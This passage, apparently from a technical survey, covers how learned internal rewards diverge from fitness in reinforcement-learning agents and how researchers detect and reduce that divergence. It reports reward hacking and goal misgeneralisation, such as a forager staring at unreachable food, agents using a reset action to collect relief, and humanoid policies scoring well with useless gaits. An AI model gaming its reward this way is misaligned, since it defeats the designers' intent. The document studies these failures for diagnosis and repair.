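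The staring forager scores badly on fitness but well on internal reward. A forager that is rewarded for eating but still drives to the lamp where food used to be scores badly on both. A researcher who looks only at fitness can't tell these two failures apart, which is why people may describe either as goal misgeneralisation.

Further learning may teach a forager to leave the lamp, but it cannot change an inherited reward for staring. Langosco and colleagues tested their agents without further training, so their tests could not reveal this difference. Brown and Young's results also suggest that learning may be slow to remove an old goal, even when pursuing it is no longer rewarded.

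Both faults can occur together. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a developer may specify an AI system's goal badly and the system may then also learn it wrongly. Likewise, a forager could inherit a reward for seeing food and learn to look for it only near lamps.

### Competent pursuit or a broken skill

Every adaptation fails under some conditions. A fish dies on land, but not because its gills were pursuing the wrong goal. Some of the failures described here may be of the same kind, so calling one of them goal misgeneralisation requires evidence that the agent is still competent. The definition in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explicitly requires that the agent keep its capabilities in the new conditions.

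Langosco and colleagues turned this requirement into a test. It compares the probability of an agent's path if the agent were heading for some goal with the path's probability under a set of rules that have no goal. They tried it on a small grid where the goal had always been in one place. When they moved the goal and the agent went to the old place, the test gave a probability above 99.9% that the agent was pursuing a goal. When they moved the starting point and the agent got stuck, the probability was about 7%. The calculation requires a list of possible goals and quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

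A simpler check is to score the agent on the goal it seems to have. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that their failing agents did well in ordinary levels. In levels where the intended goal and a substitute goal, such as reaching the corner, required different behavior, the agents scored highly on the substitute. They could still find their way around a maze.

A success rate means little unless we know how often an agent that ignores the goal would reach it anyway. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports that agents that ignored the coin still ran into it 55.5% of the time. Ordinary trained agents got it only 3.63 percentage points more often, so their success rate of about 59% was mostly accidental and is weak evidence that they had partly learned the goal.

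The same caution applies to the agents with a reset action. Those with the searched reward collected 0.637 of a possible 0.640 in relief per episode, but this does not show that they were expert at tampering. Late in training they used the reset on only 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% expected from random choice, and their choice of actions was still close to random. In Metoyer's earlier study, 77 of the 80 agents with the action reached the goal at some point and later failed, but only 7 of them had ever partly learned the task. Most of these agents had therefore never acquired a skill that they could give up to chase relief.

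Whether an agent keeps its skill affects how much harm its failure can do. An agent that has lost its skill mostly has accidents, though these can be serious in a physical robot. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent that keeps its skill can use it to reach arbitrarily bad states.

Auto-teaching robots are harder to classify. Their driving was incompetent, since nothing suggests that they were trying to hit the walls, but their learning rule was still working. It kept moving the motor outputs towards the inherited targets, as it had during the ten trials in which the robots drove well.

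## How to detect and measure the divergence

An agent with low fitness may have the wrong reward, the wrong learned goal or no working skill, and a researcher can't tell which from the fitness score. Some tests that help identify the cause use only the records an experiment already produces, while others require training new agents or running the evolution again.

### Logging both scores

The simplest check is to record fitness and total internal reward separately at regular intervals and plot both. The warning sign is internal reward that keeps rising while fitness falls. Suppose the staring forager's program totals both scores every 1,000 steps. On the open floor, the robot collects 40 units of reward and eats 20 pellets per interval. Once it settles at the glass case, it collects 100 units and eats nothing. A researcher who logged only the reward would think the robot was still improving.

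Total internal reward is comparable over time only if the reward function stays the same. If the average reward weight on food doubles in an evolving population, agents that eat as much as before receive twice as much reward for food. Comparisons across generations are safer if they use records of what the agents did, such as pieces of food eaten, or score old and new agents with one fixed reward function.

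Fitness can also fall because a policy gets worse for a while during normal training. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes ways to measure these fluctuations. If internal reward drops at the same time as fitness, unstable learning is a likelier explanation than divergence.

Rising reward with flat fitness does not prove that the reward is faulty either. In the long version of Singh and colleagues' boxes experiment, every agent's fitness stayed at zero until the food arrived halfway through, so a researcher who stopped logging before then would have rejected the best reward in the search.

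Logging policy entropy, which measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices, also helps. With seven actions, it runs from 0 for an agent that always makes the same choice to about 1.95 for one that chooses at random. In Metoyer's four sets of runs with a reset action, median entropy at the end of training was between 1.84 and 1.94, so those agents had hardly learned to prefer any action.

### Comparing rankings

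A researcher with several policies can rank them by fitness and by internal return and see how well the two rankings agree. The scores in this example are invented:

| Policy | Fitness | Internal return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 7 |
| B | 8 | 9 |
| C | 6 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 4 |
| E | 2 | 6 |

Five policies make ten pairs. The two scores agree on which policy is better in seven pairs and disagree in three (A and B, C and E, D and E). Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between rankings, is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs:

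τ = (7 − 3) / 10 = 0.4

The rank correlation between internal return and fitness runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Policy B has the highest internal return but only the second-highest fitness, so an agent that maximised its internal reward perfectly would get 2 units less fitness than the best policy.

Tau can be high even when the internal reward ranks the least fit policy first. If this happens with 100 policies and the other 99 are in the right order, only 99 of the 4,950 pairs disagree, so tau is 0.96. But learning moves an agent towards the top of the internal ranking, and so towards the least fit policy. Researchers should therefore report the fitness of the policy with the highest internal return alongside tau.

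The result also depends on which policies are compared. If they all come from the last stage of one training run, they may never visit the states where the two scores disagree.

### Rankings made by people

The same statistic can compare a reward with what a person wants. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, call their version the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person ranks some recorded episodes, and a program ranks the same episodes by their return under the reward. The coefficient is

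(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

where P is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree and Q the number on which they disagree. X counts the pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y those that tie only in the person's ranking.

In their example, a car's reward is 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that arrives safely nine times out of ten and otherwise crashes averages 4, so it ranks above a parked car by reward, but most people would rather it stayed parked. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, which gives a coefficient of (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

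The calculation requires no training. Potential-based shaping does not affect it if the episodes in each pair have the same distribution of starting states.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning. The participants chose between pairs of reward functions for a small version of Singh and colleagues' food-and-water world. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. Their average rating of the mental workload also fell with the coefficient, from 3.2 to 2.0 on a seven-point scale.

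The "expert" ranking in this study came from the task's own score, the number of steps an agent spent without hunger. The study therefore tested whether comparing a reward with the fitness measure helps people choose a reward. A real expert's ranking might be less consistent, and the study did not count the time needed to produce one.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a later study in which 11 practitioners had the harder job of setting eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing craft. Agents landed on the pad in 63% of attempts when the designer had seen the coefficient and 20% when the designer had not. The groups had only six and five people, and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

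*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the coefficient to compare a learned reward with a known one, and lists as an advantage that the result reflects all the trajectories, including those far from the top. Including them all is reasonable for measuring how well a reward describes someone's preferences, but it is a weakness for predicting what a well-trained agent will do, as in the example with 100 policies.

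People also have to check the fitness measure itself, because comparing reward with fitness cannot reveal that both are wrong. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), two of the researchers watched recordings of simulated robots and rated whether the robots had done the task and whether they had done it naturally. Their ratings of task completion correlated with the official scores at 0.78 for robot-arm tasks but 0.26 for humanoid robots. Nine of 67 learned humanoid policies received more than 75% of the available score for walking or crawling, but the raters judged all nine unnatural.

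The researchers then hand-coded policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these scored about as well. Because this test involves no learning, the flaw must be in the scoring formula.

Video of an agent does not show every kind of harm. In a simulated care task, one policy scored well for scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

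### Distances between reward functions

A researcher can also compare two reward functions directly, without training or watching an agent. Subtracting one from the other does not work. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that a reward and a large multiple of it can be far apart yet rank all policies the same way, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank policies in opposite orders.

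Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, devised a distance called EPIC that ignores such harmless differences. It works in three steps:

1. Remove any potential-based shaping from each reward R by computing C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]. The capital letters S, A and S′ stand for randomly drawn states and actions, and E is the average over them.
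2. Take a broad sample of moves from one state to another, and compute the correlation ρ between the two corrected rewards across that sample.
3. Convert the correlation into a distance, D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The correction in step 1 cancels the effect of shaping. If shaping raises the potential of state s by 1, the reward for a move out of s and the average reward for leaving s both fall by 1, and the formula subtracts the average from the reward. The final distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

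Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much an agent can lose by optimising the wrong one of the two rewards. The loss is at most

16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward and K, which is at least 1, rises if the sample under-represents the moves that the best policies make. The limit can be very loose. If every reward is +1 or −1 and γ is 0.99, no policy can lose more than 200, and the formula already allows a loss of 200 at a distance of 0.125.

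The measured distance between two rewards can depend heavily on which moves are sampled. Gleave and colleagues built a maze reward called Mirage, which matched the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gave a higher reward than the real goal did. In a sample of random movement, Mirage was 0.017 from the true reward, closer than a learned reward that trained nearly expert agents (0.036). Yet agents trained on Mirage performed very badly, with an average return of −30.4 compared with −5.2 for the true reward. When the sample combined random and expert movement, which reached the remote spot more often, Mirage's distance rose to 0.397.

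The staring forager's glass case poses a similar problem, but here even a good sample would not help much. If both rewards depend only on the state the agent arrives in, step 1 only subtracts a constant, so the correlation between the raw rewards is enough. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses this shorter form. On the open floor, the robot sees food on 20 of 50 steps and eats on one of those 20. The correlation between the reward for seeing and a reward for eating is about 0.17, so the distance is 0.64.

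If we add the glass case and take half the sampled steps from a robot staring at it, the correlation falls to 0.07, but the distance rises only to 0.68. The distance is almost the same in both arenas, although the robot eats 200 pellets in one and practically none in the other. Eating is so rare that the two rewards differ on many steps in either arena, whether or not they lead to the same behaviour.

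The STARC family of distances, introduced by Skalse and colleagues, also accounts for how the environment responds to actions. It removes shaping and any differences that average out over an action's possible results, rescales both rewards to the same size, and measures the gap between them. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues prove that a small distance is necessary and sufficient for a low worst-case loss, whereas EPIC provides only an upper limit on that loss.

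Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random worlds, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the loss from optimising the wrong reward, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. In a continuous task with a robot arm, the STARC distance had to be estimated from samples. The estimates put four test rewards in the expected order of distance from the true reward. But the estimate for a shaped copy of the true reward was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, although its real distance is 0, probably because sampling noise always adds to the total. A single STARC estimate in such a task therefore means little without others to compare it with.

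The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers such distances particularly suitable when the true reward is available. In evolutionary experiments, the true reward is often unavailable. The fitness measure may score an agent only at the end of its life, which leaves no value at each step to compare with the internal reward, and implicit fitness has no formula.

A large distance also doesn't prove that a reward is bad. In the worm world, the reward for variety is very different from a reward for eating, yet agents that learned from the variety reward ate far more.

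### Every policy under every reward

If a population contains several rewards, a researcher can train a policy on each one and then score every policy under every reward. Bolouri and colleagues do this in *Habitats* and call the table a cross-fitness matrix. Each row is a policy and each column is a reward. They rescale each column to run from 0 for the worst policy in the population to 1 for the best, because rewards can have very different scales.

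This invented matrix has three foragers in the arena with the glass case:

| Policy trained on | Score for seeing food | Score for eating food | Score for covering new floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing food | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Eating food | 0.29 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Covering new floor | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |

The diagonal entries measure how well each policy does on its own reward. They are all 1 here, so each policy is the best of the three at what it learned to do. The other entries measure how well a policy does on rewards it never trained on. The policy trained on seeing food scores 0 for eating, which shows that those two rewards conflict.

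If another policy scores higher on a reward than the policy trained on it (the diagonal entry in that reward's column), the trained policy has not learned the reward as well as it could. This comparison helps separate a learning failure from a bad reward. In one *Habitats* run with cards, a policy trained on a reward for arithmetic patterns outscored four specialists on their own rewards, which included sorting cards and laying out consecutive runs. The survival rule then removed the four specialists from the population.

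Bolouri and colleagues use the matrix to guide evolution as well as for measurement. One language model uses the matrix to plan which rewards to alter and how, and another writes the new reward programs. They compared this method with two simpler ones in the card world and on three simulated bodies, with three runs of each. With the full method, behavioural diversity, the average difference between the rows of the matrix, reached 0.38 in the final population. It was 0.22 when the program altered surviving rewards without the planning step, and 0.16 when it wrote each new reward independently. On the cheetah, a simulated running body, the evolved rewards produced a backward gallop, a low crawl and vertical jumps.

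To test usefulness, Bolouri and colleagues froze 15 policies from each method and trained a controller to switch between them on ten new card tasks. After 10,000 episodes, the controller using *Habitats* policies won 62% of its comparisons with policies trained from scratch for 20,000 episodes, counting ties as half. Controllers using policies from the two simpler methods won 53% and 47%. The 10,000 episodes for *Habitats* don't include the training that produced its 15 policies.

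The matrix shows that rewards disagree, but not which of them is right. In the forager example, a researcher couldn't tell from the scores that eating is the purpose. A researcher with a fitness measure can add it as another column to see which policies do well on it. The scores are also relative to the current population, so a policy's score can fall just because a better policy was added. The work grows with the square of the population, so 30 policies require 900 combinations, each with several test episodes.

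### Retraining and removing terms

None of the comparisons so far shows that a reward caused the behaviour. To show that, the experimenter has to change something and observe the effect.

One such test is to freeze an evolved reward and train new agents on it from scratch. Gleave and colleagues tested a method that infers a reward from an expert's behaviour while training a policy. Two versions of the method produced policies that scored −5.4 and −5.1 in the maze, as good as training on the true reward. But new agents trained on the finished rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7. The rewards were adequate along the original policies' routes but misleading elsewhere, where an untrained agent spends much of its time.

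Retraining can also reveal what Ackley and Littman call shielding, in which good instincts hide a bad evaluation network. The experimenter gives newborns the inherited evaluation network but a random action network. If they do badly while ordinary offspring thrive, the ordinary offspring probably succeed because of their instincts. A life too short for learning would produce the same result, so the experimenter should also let some of the newborns live longer.

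A new agent may also fail because the learning algorithm doesn't suit the reward. Muslimani and colleagues reduced this risk in their food-and-water study by training three kinds of learner on each reward, with several learning and exploration rates and ten random seeds.

To find out what one part of a reward does, the experimenter can set that term to zero, train new agents and compare their fitness. Reading the weights is a poor substitute. In one reward that Metoyer found by random search, dropping things had a seemingly large weight of −0.106, but each drop reduced the reward by at most 0.003 units because it barely changed the corresponding need.

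The positive reward for movement in Kanagawa and Doya's world would be a good candidate for this test. They suspect it helps newborns but hinders skilled foragers. An experimenter could remove it from birth in one group and from middle age in another. If the first group did worse than normal and the second did better, that would support their explanation.

Removing one reward term at a time can miss terms that do the same job. An agent rewarded both for seeing food and for approaching it might do just as well without either reward but starve if both were removed. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since the seven reward terms of Bailey's Ents would give 128 combinations. The effect of removing a term can also depend on the other agents. A prey animal without fear might do well in a fearful population but badly among others like itself, so the experimenter should remove the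 term from a single agent in one test and from the whole population in another.

A result from one task may not carry over to another. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 features, many from earlier papers, of methods that use language models to write rewards. Only four clearly helped across nine tasks.

### Evolution without selection

If removing a reward term makes no difference, its weight may have drifted to its present value by chance. To test this, the experimenter needs to know how the weights would evolve without selection. One way to find out is to leave the world unchanged but give each newborn the reward weights of a randomly chosen living agent instead of its parent's, with the usual mutations. Births, deaths and population size stay realistic, but weights that help an agent reproduce no longer spread for that reason. Kanagawa and Doya ran a simpler version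 that applied only their mutations.

Both versions need many runs. Fear of predators became dominant in three of Kanagawa and Doya's five default runs. If fear had a 50% chance of becoming dominant in each run, it would do so in at least three out of five runs half the time, so the count alone is no evidence that selection favoured fear.

A control run can test for drift only if it removes selection. In *Evolution of a Complex Predator-Prey Ecosystem* (2020), predators could evolve stronger attack and prey stronger resilience. After 200,000 steps, these traits reached about 5 and 5.5 with learned behaviour, and both reached about 3.5 with random behaviour. This comparison isolates the effect of learning. Selection still acted on the agents that moved at random, because a stronger predator catches more prey however it moves.

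Family trees can reveal differences between lineages that a population average hides. The program records each agent's parent and reward weights, and the researcher follows the weights down the branches. Kanagawa and Doya found the fearful and social branches of prey this way.

A weight that spread from a single ancestor may have hitchhiked, meaning that it spread because the same agents carried some other useful gene. Hitchhiking is less likely, though still possible, if the weight rose independently in several branches of the ancestry tree. A test that changes only that weight gives stronger evidence.

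### Fresh seeds, longer lives and added actions

All these tests can miss a fault that appears only in conditions the agents have not met. The simplest check is to retrain every finalist on new random seeds, as Metoyer did, to catch rewards that scored well by luck. Running agents for much longer than their ancestors lived catches signals that fail only later, as those of Godzik and colleagues' auto-teaching robots did.

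Adding an action tests whether an agent can collect reward in a way that was unavailable during its evolution. The test needs a control because an extra action also gives the agent more to explore. In Metoyer's tests of the reset action, the comparison agents had an extra action that did nothing.

A probe detects only the kinds of failure that its conditions allow to occur. For example, an experimenter who never thought of putting food behind glass would not discover that the forager stares at food it cannot reach.

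### From symptom to test

| Symptom | Likely broken link | Test that separates it from its rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness is high, but people who watch the agent find its behaviour useless | Designer's aim to fitness measure | Write a useless policy by hand and see whether it scores as well |
| Internal reward rises while fitness falls | Fitness measure to internal reward | Train new agents on the same reward, and see whether they too gain reward and lose fitness |
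| Both scores are low, but the agent moves with skill | Internal reward to learned value | Score the agent on the goal it seems to pursue, then let it keep learning |
| Both scores are low, and the agent's choices are close to random | Learning has failed | Keep the reward and change the learning algorithm or the length of life |
| Evolved agents do well, but new learners with the same reward do badly | Fitness measure to internal reward, hidden by inherited skill | Give newborns the inherited evaluator without the inherited skill, and a longer life |
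| A reward weight looks odd, but fitness is normal | Possibly none, if the weight drifted | Set the weight to zero, and compare its evolution with runs that have no selection |
| A reward scores well in the search and badly afterwards | Selection of a lucky candidate | Retrain all the finalists on the same new seeds |

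## How experimenters reduce or manage the divergence

Once experimenters have tested which link is at fault, they can choose a remedy for it. Every remedy assumes that some measure is correct, so repairing one link can worsen a fault in an earlier one. If a fitness measure favours tall towers that fall over, agents that learn from a reward matching it exactly will learn to fall over sooner.

Some remedies have already come up. Sims and Krcah changed their tests or scoring formulas after watching their creatures, and novelty search does not score agents on progress toward the goal. When agents learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, as in CoinRun, experimenters vary the training levels. The remaining methods change how an agent interprets a written reward or how the experimenter arrives at the internal reward.

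### Treating a written reward as evidence

A designer usually writes a reward with particular situations in mind, and it may be wrong in others. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the agent treat the written reward as evidence about the designer's aim instead of a definition of it. This addresses the first link in the chain, between the aim and the formula.

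In their example, a robot has to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The designer tests the reward on a training ground of dirt and grass and forgets that the robot may later meet lava. The agent works out what the designer might have wanted from this rule:

P(written reward, given true reward) ∝ exp(βV)

The left side is the probability that a designer with a given true reward would have chosen the written reward, and ∝ means "is proportional to". V is the average true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment, and β is higher for a more careful designer. Bayes' rule, which updates beliefs on evidence, then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

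The training environment has no lava, so a designer who hates lava and one who doesn't mind it would be equally likely to write the same reward. The agent's uncertainty about lava is therefore unchanged. The agent does learn that the designer prefers dirt to grass, because a designer with the opposite preference would probably have written a different reward.

The agent then samples several possible true rewards and picks the path whose lowest score across them is highest. Suppose each step subtracts 1 from the score, the path across the lava takes 5 steps and the path around it takes 9. In a sample of three rewards, crossing the lava adds 20, 0 or −20. The short path scores 15, −5 or −25, and the long path always scores −9. The short path has the better average, −5, but its worst score is −25, so the agent takes the long path. An agent that maximised the average would cross the lava, because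 the average ignores how much the scores vary.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in grid worlds where lava covered 5% of the test map and none of the training map. In the harder versions, the agent received 50 numbers for each square and no label for lava. Agents that treated the reward as evidence entered lava in fewer runs than agents that took it literally. Both kinds of agent did worse when the designer had based the reward on a terrain classifier, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

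The method would also help the staring forager if a designer had written its reward by hand for the open floor. There, a reward for seeing food and a suitably scaled reward for eating it lead to much the same behaviour, so the agent would consider that either could be the one the designer intended. Staring at the glass case is worth 10 under the first reward and nothing under the second, while searching the open floor is worth about 4.6 under both. An agent that chose the option with the better worst score would therefore leave the glass and search.

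An agent this cautious avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would go round an unexpected pot of gold, and suggest that it ask the designer instead. It can also go wrong if the true reward isn't among those it considers, and they considered only weighted sums of features. The zero point matters too, because adding a constant to a feature can change which path has the best worst-case score, though not which has the best average. In their tests, the method worked best when the average features of the training behaviour counted as zero.

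Inverse reward design assumes that the designer is limited. Singh and colleagues studied the opposite situation, in which the designer knows the fitness measure and chooses a different reward to help a limited agent. The written reward alone doesn't show which situation applies, so an agent using inverse reward design could treat a reward as unreliable when the designer had deliberately made it different from the aim.

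### Computing the reward from fitness

If the fitness measure is sound, the most direct remedy is to calculate the reward from it. In worlds where agents survive and breed without a scoring formula, Abrantes and colleagues do this by replacing the slow evolution of rewards with one fixed reward based on genes.

Let K be the sum, over all living agents, of the share of genes each one has in common with agent i. The agent itself counts as 1, an exact copy also counts as 1, and an agent with half the same genes counts as 0.5. The reward has two parts:

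- On every step that the agent survives, it receives the value of K one step later.
- On its last step, it receives K₀ + γK₁ + γ²K₂ + …, where K₀ is the value at the moment of death and the later terms are the values on the steps after it.

Over a whole life, the discounted total of the two parts equals the discounted number of copies of the agent's genes, counted from birth and continuing after its death. Maximising the reward therefore maximises fitness, provided that fitness is defined as the expected value of this discounted count.

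The reward given at death can make self-sacrifice worthwhile. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an old agent can either live for 5 more steps or let a young relative with identical genes eat it. Living those 5 steps adds about 4.1 to the count. If the food lets the relative live 20 steps longer, that adds about 8.8, so the old agent gets more reward by being eaten.

The program can't keep running the world after each death to calculate the final reward an agent receives at death. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and up to 100 agents alive, it would need 88 more steps to get within 0.1 of the correct value. Abrantes and colleagues instead estimate this reward from the learned values of the surviving relatives, giving closer relatives more weight. The reward is zero if no relatives survive.

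The experiment used a 50 by 50 grid with five founding agents, each with its own single gene. Agents ate one unit of food per step, could breed between the ages of 5 and 40 and died of old age after 50. They could also attack a neighbour, and a killer took half its victim's food.

The agents first learned to survive by attacking everyone they met, and then to gather enough food to breed. Next they stopped attacking relatives, which raised the average lifespan to its highest level. Finally, old agents that could no longer breed let younger relatives eat them. When the experimenters blocked attacks within one family at this stage, the family became smaller. Blocking them at an earlier stage made the family larger, so cannibalism helped only once the agents had learned to use it.

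Abrantes and colleagues also compared their method with CMA-ES, which searched for network weights directly and scored them by family size. They gave both methods the same small network of 23,616 weights. Their method produced larger populations, and the agents lived longer. When they put the best two families from each method in one world, the CMA-ES families soon died out. But CMA-ES was not designed for worlds where opponents keep changing, and it evolved no internal rewards, so the comparison doesn't show that a calculated reward works better than an evolved one.

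A reward that matches fitness can still be hard to learn from. A family that gathers food badly takes a while to lose members, so the penalty comes long after the mistakes. To speed up training, Abrantes and colleagues sometimes used a denser reward that counted the food relatives collected on each step. They consider it almost equivalent to the original reward in these simple worlds, but it reintroduces a small difference between reward and fitness. They also write that their reward is not guaranteed to be optimal for a given learner.

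The expected count can favour gambles that are likely to end a family line. Suppose one strategy has an equal chance of tripling a family or wiping it out each generation, and another reliably multiplies it by 1.2. After ten generations, the first strategy produces an average of about 58 members per founder and the second about 6, but a family using the first has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of still existing. Abrantes and colleagues propose, for future work, a reward based on the logarithm of the growth rate, which would penalise extinction heavily.

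The calculation also requires access to every agent's genes. The researchers describe their reward as possible only in simulation, where the program can supply it from outside. A physical robot that couldn't detect copies of its genes would need a substitute it could sense, and that substitute could diverge from fitness in the usual ways.

### Inclusive fitness in 2025

*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* starts from payoffs instead of population counts. Each agent receives its own payoff plus every other agent's payoff multiplied by the share of genes they have in common:

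rᵢ* = rᵢ + Σⱼ hᵢⱼ rⱼ

Here hᵢⱼ is the shared fraction of genes, and the sum covers all agents other than i.

The tests used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which a player who cooperates loses c and the other player gains b. A selfish player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does. With the inclusive reward, cooperating changes the player's reward by hb − c, so it increases the reward whenever h is greater than c/b, a condition biologists call Hamilton's rule. If b is twice c, h must exceed one half, so agents with six genes should help those that share at least four.

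In the first test, 64 Q-learners, one for every possible six-gene genotype, played against one another. They could recognise each opponent but not see its genes. They learned to cooperate roughly where Hamilton's rule predicts, but with ordinary rewards none of them cooperated. In the second test, agents could not recognise opponents, so they had to treat them all alike. Cooperation was more common when most of an agent's connections were to agents with the same genotype.

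These tests had a payoff table, so nobody had to decide how to measure fitness. The paper also proposes three rewards for Neural MMO, a computer game in which agents forage, fight and could be made to reproduce, but reports no experiments with them:

- A longevity reward counts each distinct living genotype once, weighted by its similarity to the agent's own.
- A replication reward counts births minus deaths, weighted in the same way.
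- A combined reward counts every living agent by its similarity, as in the reward that Abrantes and colleagues pay to a living agent.

The longevity, replication and combined rewards can differ in how they score the same event. If a family grows from 10 identical agents to 20 and stays at that size, the longevity reward doesn't change. The replication reward gives each member 10 once, and the combined reward is 10 higher on every later step.

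### Selecting rewards by what a group earns

Selection between individuals favours rewards that help the agent that has them, even when they harm everyone else. A designer who wants the group to do well can select rewards based on the group's results instead. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) tested this in two five-player games.

In Cleanup, players earn a point for each apple, but apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, which earns no points. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so players who pick too fast destroy the orchard. Players can also fine one another. The player who imposes the fine loses 1 point, and the target loses 50.

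Each player learned from its own points plus an internal reward. A tiny neural network with two hidden units computed this internal reward from how many points each of the five players had earned recently. Evolution set the network's weights as follows:

1. The program draws five policies from a population of 50 and one reward network from a separate population.
2. All five players use that reward network for a game of 1,000 steps, and their policies learn from it.
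3. Each policy's fitness depends on the points that player earned.
4. The reward network's fitness depends on the points the whole group earned.
5. The program copies and mutates successful reward networks separately from successful policies.

Separating the two populations prevents a reward network from overfitting to particular policies. If an agent passed on its reward and policy together, a reward could spread because it suited that one policy, or because the policy was strong. Instead, each game pairs the reward network with a new random set of policies, so a network that helps only a few of them scores badly in most games. The program averages scores over roughly the last thousand games, so a few lucky pairings have little effect.

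The shared reward network also protects generosity. All five players in a group use the same network, so selfish players can't exploit generous ones. A group with a selfish network earns little because all its players are selfish.

Without an internal reward, groups earned about 0 points in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest, the scores they get by picking apples as fast as possible. When each player had its own evolved reward network and random partners, groups did no better in Cleanup and only moderately better in Harvest. Groups with a shared network did as well as groups with a hand-designed aversion to inequality. Individual networks did equally well only when the program matched cooperative players with one another, which requires a reliable way to tell who is cooperative.

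The best networks differed between the games. Wang and colleagues interpret the reward that evolved in Cleanup as a simple reward for other players' success. The Harvest network was more complicated, perhaps because Harvest players also have to stop others from picking too much. A designer who wrote one social reward for both games might have missed this difference.

This remedy deliberately moves the internal reward away from the individual's own score and closer to the group's total, which might itself be the wrong measure. The policies still compete on individual points, so some pressure towards selfishness remains. The networks also received every player's exact points, whereas physical robots would have to infer how others were doing and might get it wrong.

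### Searching for reward code

Evolution can also search over rewards written as computer programs, and language models are good at writing them. Eureka, a 2023 system, gave a language model the code of a simulated environment and a description of the task. The model wrote a batch of reward functions, and Eureka trained an agent on each one. Eureka then gave the model the results for the best function, and the model wrote the next batch.

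Eureka did not keep a lasting record of its best rewards, so a bad batch could set the search back. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a pool of the five best rewards found so far and gives the language model three roles. The Explorer looks for unusual new terms. The Guardian makes small changes that stabilize training, such as rescaling a term that outweighs the others. The Evolver combines two good rewards. Early batches rely mostly on the Explorer and later ones on the other two roles.

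A normal search trains agents on 80 candidate rewards, in five batches of 16. The system uses a separate task measure, such as a walking robot's forward speed, to choose which rewards enter the pool, and the learning agents never receive this measure. At the end, the system tests the best reward again on five random seeds.

Chang and colleagues compared their system with earlier ones, using the same language model for all of them. One was RF-Agent, a 2026 system that explores possible rewards as branches of a tree. In the table, 0 is the score of agents that learned from a sparse signal for completing the task, and 1 is the score of agents that learned from rewards by the experts who built the environments:

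| Source of the reward | Average over six tasks | Average without the cabinet task |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse task signal | 0 | 0 |
| Human experts | 1 | 1 |
| Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| R2E | 2.49 | 1.36 |

Much of the advantage comes from one task, in which a robot arm opens a cabinet. Agents trained on the human reward scored only 0.123 there, so R2E's perfect score of 1 counts as more than eight times the human level. Over the other five tasks, R2E's average is still 36% above the human level.

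In a task with two robot hands and a pen, more searching raised the agents' success rate from 39% after one batch to 90% after five and 92% after seven. But the search improves whatever the task measure counts. If that measure is forward speed, the search will favour a reward that produces a fast but useless gait over one that produces a slower walk. This can happen with standard measures. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, humanoid robots scored well for movements that human raters found unnatural.

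A language model may write fewer bad candidate rewards because its training text describes how people normally want robots to move, but the search still uses the outer measure to select among those candidates. Automating the search therefore means the designer no longer has to write rewards but still has to check the measure.

### Allowing a bonus only if it costs nothing

An exploration bonus can help an agent in one task but distract it in another. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes that the agent should choose, among the policies that earn the maximum task reward, the one that earns the largest bonus, so that pursuing the bonus doesn't reduce task reward.

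The difficulty is that nobody knows the maximum in advance. The method turns the rule into a min-max problem, in which one part of the program raises a quantity and another lowers it:

min over α ≥ 0 of max over π of [M(π) + α(T(π) − T*)]

M(π) is the expected total of task reward and bonus under policy π, T(π) is the task reward alone, and T* is the highest possible task reward. If the policy earns less task reward because it pursues the bonus, T(π) − T* is negative, and a large α penalizes the loss heavily.

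The program estimates T* by training a second policy on the task reward alone. It improves the two policies in turn, then raises α if the policy with the bonus earns less task reward than the other, or lowers α if it earns more. With a step size of 0.01, a shortfall of 20 points raises α by 0.2.

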